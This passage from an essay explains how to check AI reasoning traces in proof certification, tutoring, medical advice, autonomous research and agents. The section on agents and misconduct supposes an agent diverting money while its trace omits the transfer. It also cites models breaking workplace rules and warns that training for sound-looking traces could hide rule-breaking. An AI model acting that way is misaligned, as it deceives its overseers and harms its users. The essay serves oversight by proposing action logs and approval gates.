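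The scoring of the third test, in October 2026, reflected this burden. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and a wrong proof could score below zero while a blank scored zero. Under this scoring, a system that can't tell whether its proof is sound does better to submit nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Siege, which is built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Both the problems and the scoring had changed since June, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't directly measure progress.

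AI has also proved much more famous results since June. OpenAI's system settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. The code is about 17 million lines long. MoveTheNeedle.news (2026) reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* that two Lean organisations endorsed the proof the next day.

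Their endorsement rested on four checks, which the Chinese outlet 新智元 describes in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026):

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used a definition that experts had already examined in Lean's main library.
- The whole body of code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
- Nothing in the code changes a definition or adds an assumption. Two tools compared the theorem with a fresh copy of the statement.
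- Other proof checkers accept the proof too, in case Lean itself has a fault. One of them took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can stop there. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes the certification as replacing a referee's judgement with a machine's check. Its author also formalised a failed proof of their own, and the software showed exactly where the argument stopped.

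Mathematicians usually want understanding as well as a true-or-false verdict. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because a solution nearly always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified, taught and applied elsewhere. The medallists fear that producing verdicts ever faster will crowd out this work.

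In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that the meaning of "understanding" has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs, and that groups of mathematicians can interpret an AI's proof after it appears. The two sides disagree about who should explain a proof and when. On either view, someone eventually needs a readable argument with sound steps, which a formal certificate doesn't supply.

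### Teaching and medical advice

Tutoring needs sound steps as well as right answers, because pupils learn the method from the steps. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it would be better for a tutor to decline a question than to explain it wrongly.

When a student writes the solution, the teacher has to find the particular mistake. In one problem from Hsu and colleagues, two trains of equal length travel in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h, and the faster passes the slower in 144 seconds. A student correctly calculated 400 metres but gave it as the length of each train instead of their combined length. Each train is 200 metres long. Telling the student only that 400 is wrong would not explain the mistake. The model o1-mini was good at judging whether whole solutions were correct, but it listed exactly the same wrong steps as the teachers only 42% of the time. It is an old model, so the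 gap may be smaller now.

Newer systems mark in much finer detail. *What a difference two years make* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra marked a handwritten physics exam against 95 separate criteria, each scored all or nothing. The model had the worked solutions and gave credit for work that followed consistently from an earlier mistake. This lenient rule for steps after an error suits an exam because the later steps still show what the student can do. A tutor's own explanation needs the strict rule, because valid algebra doesn't help a pupil if it starts from a wrong number.

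In medicine, the harm from a missed error can far outweigh the effort of a review, and doctors choosing a treatment usually have no known correct answer to check against. These are both reasons for a clinician to read every trace that affects a patient. The clinician should first compare each statement about the patient with the medical record, since the models in Xu and colleagues' tests often ignored changed details. Software can compare the later steps with the local guideline, but it may miss omissions, as the *MedPRMBench* team's scorer often did. Patients can't do this review, so a system that advises them directly needs to show its sources and refer doubtful cases to a clinician.

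### Scientific research by AI

Research results rarely come with an answer key, and other scientists build on the methods as well as the conclusions. Some fields have a strong outside check, such as a proof checker or a laboratory measurement. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks, mostly in computing. They found that code had been released for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Nine of the systems ran the whole cycle from hypothesis to result by themselves. An outside check had confirmed the results of only one, which predates language-model agents.

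Interpreting even a physical experiment requires sound steps. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new materials, and later criticism of how it had identified them.

A trace can also mislead because of what it omits. Suppose an agent tests 20 treatments that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent reports only a test that looked effective, every step in its report may be correct even though the conclusion is false. A reviewer therefore needs the record of all 20 tests and has to judge how the agent chose which one to report.

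### Agents and signs of misconduct

For agents that spend money or change files, the check has to come before the action. Checking every step this way would be slow, and a user who gets fifty approval requests a day may stop reading them, so it makes sense to reserve these checks for steps that the user can't undo. An agent can search for trains freely and correct its mistakes later, but a program should hold a payment until the log contains the user's approval. The same program can move files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them, so that the user can restore them.

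The checker also needs access to the rules. A program given only the user's request would miss violations of rules in internal documents. In workplace tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, models broke those rules far more often than rules the user had stated.

People who read traces for signs of misconduct need faithful traces rather than sound ones, or at least traces that don't hide what they are looking for. An agent that diverts money could make only true statements about the accounts in its trace and leave out the transfer. The reader should compare the trace with an independent log of the agent's actions.

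Training a model to write traces that look sound could make this task harder. For example, the agents in the workplace tests might stop writing down the rules but keep breaking them.

### Matching the check to the use

| Use | Standard to apply | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a known answer | The answer is right | A program compares it with a reliable key |
| Code with tests | The program does all that the user asked | Tests that the model didn't write, plus human review of what they miss |
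| Proof, to learn whether a theorem is true | Every formal step is valid and the statement is the intended one | A proof checker for the steps, people for the statement |
| Proof, to understand why it is true | Every written step is sound and readable, with sources | Expert referees, helped by models that raise concrete objections |
| Teaching | Every step is sound and the pupil can follow it | A step checker, with a teacher reviewing its flags |
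| Medical advice | Every step fits the patient's record and the guideline | A clinician reads the trace, including for omissions |
| Scientific research by AI | The evidence supports the claim, and others can repeat the work | Full logs, independent reruns and outside measurements |
| Agents that spend money or change files | Each action respects the user's wishes and other people's rules | A program blocks irreversible actions until it finds approval |
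| Reading traces for misconduct | The trace is faithful | Comparison with action logs, and experiments on the model |

A trace that serves several of these uses must meet each standard separately. If a hospital keeps a model's reasoning both to guide treatment and to investigate accidents, the doctor needs the steps to be medically sound and the investigator needs them to be faithful.
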